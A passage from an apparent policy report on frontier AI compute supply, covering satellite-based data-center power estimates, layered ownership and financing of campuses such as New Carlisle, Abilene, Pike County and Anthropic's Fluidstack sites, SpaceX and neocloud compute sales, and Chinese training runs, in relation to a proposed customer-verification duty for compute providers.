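Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, satellite images and its earlier research, then looks for permits and company statements about them. In its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the main step is measuring a site's chillers and cooling towers to infer how much power it can use. This works because the cooling equipment is too large to hide and a data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat.

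Dividing that total by about 1.3 typically gives the IT power. For Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, TechSpot reports an estimate of about 691 megawatts, which Epoch AI based on land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment:

691 MW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 530 MW of IT power.

Estimating computing capacity from power requires knowing which chips are inside, which satellite images do not show. At the rates given earlier, 530 megawatts would power about 370,000 H100e if every chip were an H100, or about 640,000 if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI narrows the range using company statements and the chips available at the time, but its power estimates are still more reliable than its estimates of computing capacity.

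Epoch AI estimates opening dates by following construction through successive images and checking the timelines in permit applications. It judged from an image taken on September 26, 2025, that the first two buildings at Abilene were probably fully running. In November 2025 it expected New Carlisle to pass 1 gigawatt of total power in January 2026 and Abilene in July. The tracked sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt, so a regulator watching the images would usually have at least a year's notice.

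Power records can give even earlier notice. In Ohio, the utility AEP is planning about 50 miles of very-high-voltage line specifically for the campus that OpenAI will lease, and the line needs state approval. But plans are a poor guide to what companies will build. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, almost nine times the total power capacity of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks.

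Analysts also disagree about existing sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as the first campus to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders cannot easily find out why. SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, and Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to read the satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

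The site records are also incomplete. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its records covered 44% of the world's AI compute. A training run that matches no known site could therefore have taken place at a site outside them.

### Why site records rarely identify the user

An observer cannot tell from a chiller whether the chips it cools are training Claude or ranking advertisements. Permits usually name the company building the site or the power plant, which may not be the company that will use the chips. The Ohio campus entered a federal permitting program in June 2026, two months before OpenAI announced it would be the tenant.

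Epoch AI marks how sure it is of each site's user. Its *Google Omaha* record gives about 199,000 H100 equivalents and lists Google as the chip owner, but labels the user, Google DeepMind, "speculative". For Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, Globaia's published copy of the records rates Alibaba's ownership "confident" but its use of the site "likely".

A single entry may also cover several separate computing clusters, because Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. The buildings may be used for experiments, training or serving users. A campus big enough for a frontier training run is therefore not evidence that one happened there. Identifying the user usually takes an announcement or a contract.

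### The layers of a campus

Contracts often split a campus among several companies. One may secure the land and power, another own the building, a third own the chips, a fourth operate the site, and a fifth use the chips for its own computing jobs.

| Campus | Land and power | Building | Chips | Day-to-day operation | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
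| Abilene, Texas | Lancium | Crusoe and investors | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft's own teams |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Joint venture of Blue Owl and Meta | Same joint venture | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Pike County, Ohio (planned) | SB Energy, partly on federal land | SB Energy | Buyer not announced | SB Energy | OpenAI |
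| Lake Mariner, New York (Anthropic Direct) | TeraWulf | TeraWulf's project companies | AI XPV, a financing vehicle | Fluidstack | Anthropic |

The land and building entries for the first four campuses are based on what the companies had announced by late 2025, and the arrangements may have changed since.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A company that owns the land and buildings may therefore own only about a third of the campus by value.

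New Carlisle is an ordinary but very large cloud rental. Amazon controls every layer except the workload, so it can measure Anthropic's usage and cut off its access. At Abilene, Oracle rents the buildings and installs its own chips, so the landlord's tenant is Oracle rather than OpenAI.

Microsoft uses the name Fairwater for several sites, including the one in Wisconsin. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected a Fairwater campus to start operating in March 2026 and to be complete by September 2027, with the equivalent of 5 million H100s. Fairwater may not count as a dedicated campus, because Microsoft can divide its chips between OpenAI and its own teams. If Microsoft moved some chips from OpenAI's work to its own, rented capacity would become in-house capacity with no visible change at the site.

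A developer can rent a building without renting the computing inside it, as Meta does at Hyperion. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% and Meta 20%. Meta leases the buildings for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also protected the investors against a fall in the site's value, which let the project's bonds trade like Meta's own debt, according to 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. Meta owns the chips and runs its own work on them. Under the definition used for the earlier tallies, a training run at Hyperion would count as in-house, and no outside supplier would have records of it.

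### OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio

In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center. OpenAI (2026) gives the size as about 8 gigawatts of IT power. Some reports, such as *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), give 10 gigawatts, but that is the amount of new power generation planned.

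The lease runs for 20 years, and OpenAI starts paying for each part only when it is finished. SB Energy expects to deliver the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly using existing power infrastructure, and to continue building until 2032. The later parts need new power plants and transmission lines, and the whole project still depends on permits and financing. OpenAI says it contracted for the capacity partly for frontier training, so this campus is more clearly relevant to the rental claim than one meant only for serving users.

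Nvidia will supply all the AI computing equipment, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and guarantee part of the value of the lease for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains how the guarantee works. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or fails to pay its rent, SB Energy can look for another tenant or sell the assets. Nvidia then pays the difference between what SB Energy recovers and a guaranteed minimum, up to $105 billion in total. Nvidia can also take over the lease or help find the new tenant. OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays.

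The $105 billion limit on what Nvidia might owe is high. At Epoch AI's typical $14 billion per gigawatt, 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $60 billion, excluding computing hardware. The limit may be higher than that because it relates to the value of a long lease and this campus needs so much new power infrastructure.

OpenAI's announcement does not identify who will buy the chips. At $30 billion per gigawatt, chips for the whole campus would cost about $240 billion. If Oracle or another cloud company buys them, OpenAI will be a cloud customer in Ohio, as it is in Abilene. If OpenAI buys them, it will train on its own hardware in a rented building, as Meta plans to do at Hyperion. If a financing vehicle buys them, the arrangement will resemble Anthropic Direct.

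### How Anthropic Direct works

Under Anthropic Direct, the chips that Anthropic leases go into dedicated facilities that other companies run for it. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first facility opened in 2026. Anthropic usually commits to the building early and the chips later. In its filing, Anthropic says it does this to secure capacity "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips).

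A developer that already has land, permits and a large power connection sets up a project company, which borrows money to build the data center and owns it when it is finished. The project company leases the building to Fluidstack, a company that develops and operates data centers, and Fluidstack provides the capacity to Anthropic. In August, Epoch AI identified five such projects: Lake Mariner, Barber Lake, Abernathy, River Bend and Meridian Arc. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf must complete the buildings, and Fluidstack pays rent as each one is ready.

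Another company, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors to buy racks of Google-designed TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic. It is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists to carry out one transaction. Anthropic's rent is meant to pay the interest and repay most of the debt, and the racks are collateral for the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and around $24 billion is due to be released by summer 2027.

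| | Buildings | First batch of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.43 gigawatts at five sites | More than 1 gigawatt |
| Owner | Project companies | AI XPV Platform |
| Debt | $15.2 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Lease term | Ten years at Lake Mariner, plus two optional five-year extensions | Five years |
| Who pays the owner | Fluidstack, which charges Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who backs the debt | Google, partly | Broadcom, up to about $29 billion |

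Google and Broadcom back the debt because lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a bad year, and both companies gain when more TPUs are used. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom can take over the chip lease or arrange a sale of the racks, then cover most of the protected lenders' losses.

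The interest rates give some idea of what Broadcom's promise is worth. Of the debt it protects, $24 billion pays 5.75% and $6 billion pays 1 percentage point more than US government bonds. The remaining $4.5 billion has no protection from Broadcom and pays 8.5%. The 2.75-point gap between 5.75% and 8.5% overstates the value of the promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

The $125.2 billion of chip rent in Anthropic's filing is more than three times the vehicle's debt, so it probably covers much more than the first gigawatt. Bloomberg reported in August that Broadcom was seeking over $60 billion of further debt for Anthropic's chips (cited in Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

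Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the rent. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the loan covers the quarterly fees on an equipment lease without giving Anthropic cash. The interest is normally 9%, rising to 13% during a breach of the agreement, and is added to the debt each quarter. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that some defaults could make much of the lease debt due immediately while limiting Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it.

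Rijo describes fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes to Broadcom, while Epoch AI describes rent that Anthropic pays to AI XPV. The accounts may differ because Broadcom signed a large lease and is passing batches of chips to financing vehicles, or because there are separate leases for different chips. In either case, Anthropic leases the chips from another company.

More campuses are planned. In a TeraWulf filing, Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. In August, Anthropic announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centers only for Anthropic. Funds run by Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean investor GIC will own Theseus and provide most of the equity, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). The partners did not disclose sites, amounts or opening dates.

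Anthropic orders the facilities, influences their design and pays to use them, but at the five Fluidstack sites it neither owns nor runs the buildings. It is therefore misleading to say that Anthropic is building its own data centers, though Anthropic encourages the idea in its publicity. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment "building data centers with Fluidstack". In June 2026 The US News' *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* described plans to "lease and operate its own data centers". Forlini likewise called Anthropic Direct "essentially standing up its own data centers", but also explained that partners would secure and manage the sites.

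### Whether a dedicated lease amounts to ownership

These are arguably still rentals, because other companies own the assets and can take them back if Anthropic stops paying. When the five-year chip lease ends, the vehicle still owns the racks. The rental claim requires only that a company other than the developer supply the capacity, and here several do.

The argument that these leases amount to ownership rests on who uses the machines and who pays for them. Each campus has a single user, which cannot simply return the chips when it needs fewer. Anthropic's rent repays most of the money borrowed to buy them. Anthropic also pays uncapped costs that a cloud customer would not normally be billed for, such as fuel for dedicated gas plants. The financing vehicle's legal owner, a part of the investment firm Apollo called Atlas SP, put in $800 million, about 2% of the vehicle's funding. Anthropic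 is therefore in a similar position to a company that bought the chips with a loan.

For customer verification, who legally owns the machines matters less than who can stop them. Amazon can suspend Anthropic's access at New Carlisle remotely, and Oracle can do the same to OpenAI at Abilene. AI XPV has a claim on the racks, but the remedies Epoch AI describes apply only if Anthropic stops paying. Fluidstack runs the facilities and could presumably cut the power, as could SB Energy in Ohio. Cutting the power could stop the developer's service to its users as well as the training run, and a contract might forbid it unless the tenant had defaulted or a government had ordered it.

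These suppliers also see less of the workload. A landlord can read the electricity meter, and the chip owner knows how many racks it has leased. Together they could calculate an upper limit on the FLOP used, but at this scale the limit is nearly useless. A gigawatt of TPUs provides about 1.4 million H100e. At 34% of its rated speed, it would get through 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.34) ≈ 210,000 seconds, or about two and a half days.

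The campus would pass that total every few days even if it only answered users' questions. Identifying a training run requires knowing which chips worked together and for how long. A cloud provider may have records of this, but Anthropic uses its own software to assign work to chips, so it may be the only company with those records at a Fluidstack site.

The risk is divided among more companies. Anthropic bears most of it while it can pay, since it owes the rent even if better chips become available. If it defaults, the losses fall on Broadcom, Google and the lenders. In Ohio, SB Energy bears the risk of delay because OpenAI pays nothing for unfinished capacity. Nvidia bears much of the later risk that OpenAI cannot pay. The companies backing the leases therefore have good reason to monitor the tenants' finances but much less reason to limit how much the tenants train, since Broadcom, Google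 and Nvidia all profit from demand for chips.

On balance, the Fluidstack campuses are rentals and should be counted as rented capacity in any total for Anthropic. They are weaker support for customer verification than New Carlisle or Abilene, because the companies that own the assets know who the customer is but little about what it does. The customer could also change. Google can take over the Lake Mariner lease after a default, Broadcom the chip lease and Nvidia the Ohio lease, and satellite images would not show the change.

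## Neoclouds and SpaceX as sellers of frontier-scale compute

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic bought at most about 6% of their computing, by value, directly from companies other than hyperscalers. By the third quarter of 2026 the share was probably at least 22%, mostly because of one new seller, SpaceX. Neoclouds may supply more than they sell directly, because Microsoft rents machines from them and resells access.

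### CoreWeave's capacity and who buys it

Neoclouds often quote the power they have under contract, which includes unfinished data centers. CoreWeave (2025) told investors that it had 2.9 gigawatts under contract in September 2025, but only about 590 megawatts was active. By the end of June 2026, it had about 3.7 gigawatts under contract and 1.5 gigawatts active, according to The Energy Mag. Contracted power was therefore about five times active power in 2025 and two and a half times in 2026.

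Depending on the mix of chips, 1.5 gigawatts could power between 1.0 and 1.8 million H100e, which is comparable to all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. But frontier developers bought only a small part of CoreWeave's capacity directly. Most of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, about $3.7 billion, apparently came from Microsoft.

Parameter reports a $6.5 billion expansion of CoreWeave's business with OpenAI, alongside the Meta contract. In April 2026 CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors searched CoreWeave's 2026 securities filings that summer and found no mention of Anthropic, so a regulator relying on those filings would not have learned that Anthropic was a customer.

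Other neoclouds' frontier contracts are smaller or less certain. At the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's contracts, Nebius's $3 billion deal with Meta would pay for about 51,000 H100e. Nscale's and Lambda's contracts with Anthropic are still conditional, and most of Lambda's commitment ends if Lambda cannot lease a building. Fluidstack began opening sites for Anthropic only in 2026, and TeraWulf's Kentucky campus will not be ready until late 2027 or early 2028.

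### Who knows the end user when capacity is resold

Suppose CoreWeave has 35,000 GB200 chips in one leased building. OpenAI rents 20,000 from CoreWeave directly and the other 15,000 through Microsoft, then uses all of them for a 60-day training run. At 34% of rated speed, the suppliers' records would look like this:

| Company | Its customer | Computing it can attribute to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | CoreWeave | None |
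| CoreWeave | OpenAI and Microsoft | 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The run takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither supplier's records show a customer passing 10²⁶. CoreWeave hosts every chip and might notice heavy traffic between the two groups, but it could not be sure whether OpenAI or Microsoft's own model team was using the second. Microsoft would have to tell CoreWeave who the end user was, or both companies would have to report their figures to someone who could add them up.

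Resale also makes the neoclouds' share of frontier capacity hard to estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23.3 billion on compute in 2025. CoreWeave earned at most $1.4 billion from customers other than Microsoft, or 6% of that total. If Microsoft resold everything it rented from CoreWeave to OpenAI at cost, CoreWeave's share could be as high as 22%. The true figure is probably lower because Microsoft has many other customers, though it also rents from other neoclouds.

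### How SpaceX became a compute provider

SpaceX's first known computing customer was Cursor. SpaceX's *S-1/A* describes an April 2026 agreement to supply Cursor with chips and possibly develop models with it. Within months, SpaceX bought Cursor, so a customer it might have had to verify became part of the company.

Anthropic followed on May 6, announcing that it would use all of Colossus 1. According to the version of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted two weeks later, either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, with no minimum period. By June SpaceX had disclosed a three-month minimum and described a larger deal that included part of Colossus 2. Musk called it a 180-day lease and said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had wanted the short term.

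Google signed a similar agreement on June 5. *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (Reuters, 2026) reports that deliveries would build up through September at a reduced fee before the full price applied. Anthropic's October filing disclosed a much larger arrangement, which *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with the June terms.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google, June terms |
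|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | Not reported | About 110,000 |
| Full monthly price | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 | $920 million, from October 2026 |
| End | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Most the customer could pay | About $46 billion | $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
| When either side can first give 90 days' notice | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | After December 2026 |

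The exit rights make the totals misleading. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, calculated that the two customers might have to pay only about $9 billion of a $75 billion headline figure. That calculation assumed Anthropic could give notice from the day it signed. The October terms are firmer, but Anthropic could still exit both agreements by the end of May 2027.

SpaceX can also leave, and wants to keep that option. It told investors that the structure would let it take back capacity for its own projects if necessary. When the Securities and Exchange Commission asked why it had not filed the Anthropic agreements, SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to make replacing Anthropic sound easy, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic, but the chip shortage makes the claim fairly plausible.

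SpaceX had a strong financial reason to start renting out compute. Its AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, twice that business's revenue. Fortune (2026) calculated that the original Anthropic and Google contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue. The AI business made its first profit in the third quarter of 2026.

### What Anthropic pays for

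The June contract probably gave Anthropic about 520,000 H100e. Colossus 1 accounts for about 280,000, from roughly 230,000 chips. If the remaining 95,000 chips are GB200s at Colossus 2, they provide another 240,000. The price is then

$1.25 billion ÷ (520,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $3.29 per H100e-hour.

That is about two and a half times the $1.34 that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's longer contracts. Google pays more per chip than Anthropic, $11.46 an hour compared with $5.27, probably in part because Google's chips are newer. If they are all GB200s, Google pays about $4.53 per H100e-hour.

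At the June price, $3.1 billion a month would buy about 1.3 million H100e. SpaceX probably cannot supply that much and still meet its other commitments. In May, Epoch AI reported a target of about 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2, which would bring the two sites' total to roughly 1.7 million. Google's chips might take up 280,000 of those, and SpaceX also needs capacity for its own Grok models. Either Anthropic agreed to a higher price in the later deals, or SpaceX is building more than it planned in May.

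### Customer B

SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus but not in any filing since. Its later reports refer to a "Customer B" that buys computing from its AI business. This customer provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5%, or $5.03 billion, in the third. Anthropic's bill for short-term compute that quarter was almost the same amount, but Anthropic's filing does not name the seller.

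Bloomberg linked these filings on October 29 by reporting that Customer B is Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The disclosed contract terms support Bloomberg's report. Google cannot be Customer B on those terms, because it would pay only $2.76 billion a quarter at full price and was still paying the reduced fee in the third quarter. Anthropic's June contract, at $3.75 billion a quarter, would also have been too small, but Anthropic has disclosed that the companies amended and added to their agreements between May and October. If Customer B is not Anthropic, SpaceX has another, undisclosed customer spending at the rate of a frontier developer, which would matter even more to a regulator.

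### Training or serving users

Anthropic seems to have rented Colossus mainly to run finished models. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the capacity would go primarily to inference for Claude subscribers. The report describes the plan in May, when the contract was less than half its present size. Anthropic has not disclosed how it uses the capacity it added later.

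The hardware would certainly allow training, since xAI built Colossus 1 for that purpose. Under the contract, Anthropic keeps ownership of its AI models. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it signed the deal, so the site serves both a frontier developer that owns the machines and another that rents some of them.

Even if Anthropic uses Colossus only for serving, the deal could free chips at Amazon and Google for training, which a duty on hyperscalers would still cover. But the terms could change quickly. If Anthropic moved a training run to Memphis, a regulator that had exempted SpaceX because its compute was mostly used for serving would not see the run.

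Google probably rents SpaceX's compute for its cloud customers rather than for DeepMind, judging from Pichai's explanation of Google's earlier leases. That would create another resale chain, in which Google knows who the end users are but SpaceX doesn't. Those users could in principle include Anthropic, which would then be renting from SpaceX both directly and through Google.

### The share from outside the hyperscalers

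Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it spent a quarter of that between July and September, its and Anthropic's combined compute bill was about $22.4 billion. Assuming Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX's $5.0 billion was 22% of this total. Adding all $2.58 billion of CoreWeave's revenue from the previous quarter, to allow for direct sales and resale, raises the share to 34%.

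These shares fall considerably after adjusting for price. SpaceX charges two and a half times the usual rate, so $5.0 billion buys as much computing there as $2.0 billion would elsewhere.

| | Share by spending | Share by computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX alone | 22% | About 10% |
| SpaceX and all of CoreWeave | 34% | About 24% |

A premium this large means that SpaceX supplied about 30% of Anthropic's computing that quarter, although it received half of Anthropic's spending. The 50% premium used earlier implies a share of 40%. Both estimates depend on what Anthropic pays its other suppliers, which it does not publish.

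### A few more large sellers

The market was highly concentrated in 2025. Microsoft alone probably received more than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on compute, including any money it passed on to CoreWeave. OpenAI's audited accounts, which Cape Fear Advisors cites from press reports, show that about half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. That is slightly more than OpenAI's entire reported cloud bill, so some of it probably paid for things other than cloud services.

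Future contracts are spread more widely. This table combines the known commitments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to companies that rent out computing:

| Supplier | Customers | Amount | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | OpenAI, Meta | $320 billion | 26% |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | $295 billion | 49% |
| Amazon | OpenAI, Anthropic | $248 billion | 69% |
| Google | Anthropic, Meta | $131 billion | 79% |
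| SpaceX | Anthropic | Up to $121 billion | 89% |
| Nscale | Anthropic | Up to $45 billion | 93% |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | $43 billion | 96% |
| Lambda | Anthropic | $35 billion | 99% |
| Akamai and Nebius | Anthropic, Meta | $15 billion | 100% |

Three suppliers account for more than half of the total and five for almost 90%. SpaceX and the smaller sellers account for 21%, or 46% if Oracle is grouped with them instead of with the hyperscalers. The 21% would fall to about 7% if Anthropic stopped renting from SpaceX as early as possible and the Nscale and Lambda contracts collapsed.

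CoreWeave's amount may be too low, because its customers had signed contracts worth $104 billion by June and added more than $25 billion soon after. Even if all $129 billion were counted as frontier capacity, three suppliers would still have more than half, and the count would include whatever Microsoft resells twice.

Musk puts the number of neoclouds at more than 200, but few can supply a frontier developer at the scale it wants. IDC (2026) argues that Anthropic went to SpaceX because it needed a larger single block of capacity than CoreWeave, Lambda or Nebius could offer. This is an analyst's interpretation, but it fits the high price Anthropic was willing to pay. The evidence suggests that neoclouds have added a few large sellers to a market that remains concentrated. A regulator could list most of these sellers, though a list made in April 2026 would probably have left out SpaceX.

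A single training run needs much less capacity than these contracts provide. About 15,000 GB200s, using roughly 32 megawatts, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. CoreWeave had almost 50 times that much active power in June, and even Nebius's contract with Meta would pay for enough chips. A developer satisfied with a run of that size could therefore choose a seller with a tiny share of the market.

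## Owned clusters, state compute and domestic clouds in China

Chinese developers use their own machines, Chinese clouds and Nvidia chips in other countries, and public records rarely show which of these trained a given model. Renting is probably common, but the suppliers are mostly Chinese companies, which a US or allied customer-verification duty cannot reach, or data-center operators elsewhere in Asia. A duty limited to the large American clouds would cover little of this training.

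### The runs with a public record

Chinese training runs are small compared with the largest American ones, partly because many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts. The model contains many specialized parts, its experts, and activates only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A common estimate of training compute multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, applies this to LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan:

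6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cunningham estimates that training Kimi K3, which the Beijing developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens. The formula gives a slightly lower figure, 2.2 × 10²⁵, for K3's 104 billion active parameters, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the amount of text. Either figure is about a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

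K3 nevertheless scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). On these estimates, a duty that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered K3's pretraining even if Moonshot had done all of it on Amazon's cloud.

The table uses the same labels as the earlier table of American and European runs. "Reported" means someone other than the developer named the host. Sizes are again in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

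| Model | Date | Size (10²⁵ FLOP) | Hardware | Host | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.34 | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Stated |
| Four models on Epoch AI's list | By mid-2025 | At least 1 each | Not checked | Not checked | Epoch AI (size only) | Not checked |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 2025 | No figure | About 6,000 Huawei Ascend | Probably Huawei | Cunningham (chips only) | Inferred |
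| Alibaba's latest Qwen models | As of May 2026 | No figure | Nvidia | Southeast Asian data centers, at least in part | Carnegie Endowment | Reported |
| ByteDance's latest models | As of May 2026 | No figure | Nvidia | Southeast Asian data centers, at least in part | Carnegie Endowment | Reported |
| Zhipu's GLM models | As of May 2026 | No figure | Huawei Ascend for at least one model | Not checked | Hugging Face (chips only) | Not checked |
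| Tencent's Hunyuan models | As of May 2026 | No figure | Not checked | Not checked | – | Not checked |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 (preview) | No figure | Probably Nvidia, with Ascend for some stages | Unknown | Cunningham | Inferred |
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | 1.0 | More than 50,000 Chinese chips | Unknown | Cunningham (chips only) | Unknown |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.2–2.4 | Possibly Nvidia GB300 | Possibly a data center in Thailand | A White House official | Disputed |

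DeepSeek-V3 is the only run whose developer named the host, and it is the oldest and smallest of the runs with an estimate. These records are therefore not enough to tally rented and in-house runs as was done earlier. Leaving these runs out has little effect on a worldwide count of FLOP, since LongCat and K3 together would add only about 2% to the earlier total, but it has more effect on a count of runs or developers.

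The hardware column also has little in it because Chinese developers disclose little about their chips. Hugging Face audited hardware disclosure for the 4,000 most-downloaded open models as of May 2026, and Zhipu was the only notable laboratory it could record as using Huawei's Ascend chips. Others may use them without saying so.

### DeepSeek's own cluster and its newer chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. Before the US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, set up DeepSeek in 2023. The new company could use the cluster from the start, so it did not need a cloud provider for its early research. The cluster had a peak speed of roughly 3,200 H100e, which was large for a new laboratory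 but small by the standards of American developers a year later.

For V3, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's technical report describes the cluster as its own and puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, a figure also quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). If all the chips worked throughout, that is about 57 days. At 34% of rated speed, the chips would get through

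2.788 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

V3 is therefore a well-documented case of in-house training, although it used only a third of the compute needed for the 10²⁵ list. The chip-hours exclude earlier experiments, for which DeepSeek gave no total.

Much less is known about V4. DeepSeek said that it had optimized the model for Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Neither account establishes where DeepSeek did the pretraining. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a method for overlapping computation and communication that DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The version it released is for Nvidia's chips. The tests show that DeepSeek had access to both kinds of hardware, but it could have run them on a small number of either company's chips.

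According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors in a private session in July 2026 that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham concludes that these chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) supports the point about post-training, since it describes post-training V4 models on a large Ascend system.

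Pretraining on the same fleet would be slow. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for a run the size of K3. At that rate, 16,000 would need

49 × 50,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 153 days.

DeepSeek could have waited five months, but that would have left it few Huawei chips for anything else. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs, and V4 was more likely trained on Nvidia hardware too. Nobody has shown who owns that hardware. Even for the Huawei chips, "allocated" could mean bought or rented.

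### Chinese companies with their own clouds

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei all rent out computing and build their own models. When they train in their own data centers, they, like Google, have no outside customer to verify. But little public evidence links their models to particular sites, even to Alibaba's own data center at Zhangbei.

More is known about Meituan's cluster, but not about who owns it. Meituan reported training LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, each with less memory than an H800. Cunningham infers that they were probably similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, because Huawei's later chips have more memory. If so, the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or just over a month. Meituan arranged the chips in groups of up to 48 machines and wrote its training software around their limits. This suggests that Meituan controlled the cluster closely for a long time, as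 an owner or a tenant with a dedicated site would.

LongCat is the strongest evidence that a Chinese company can complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP without American chips. But it performs well below the leading models, and Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of the capacity of a large Chinese cloud site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) inferred the site's power from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does for other sites. They excluded one of the three zones because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. The other two had four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

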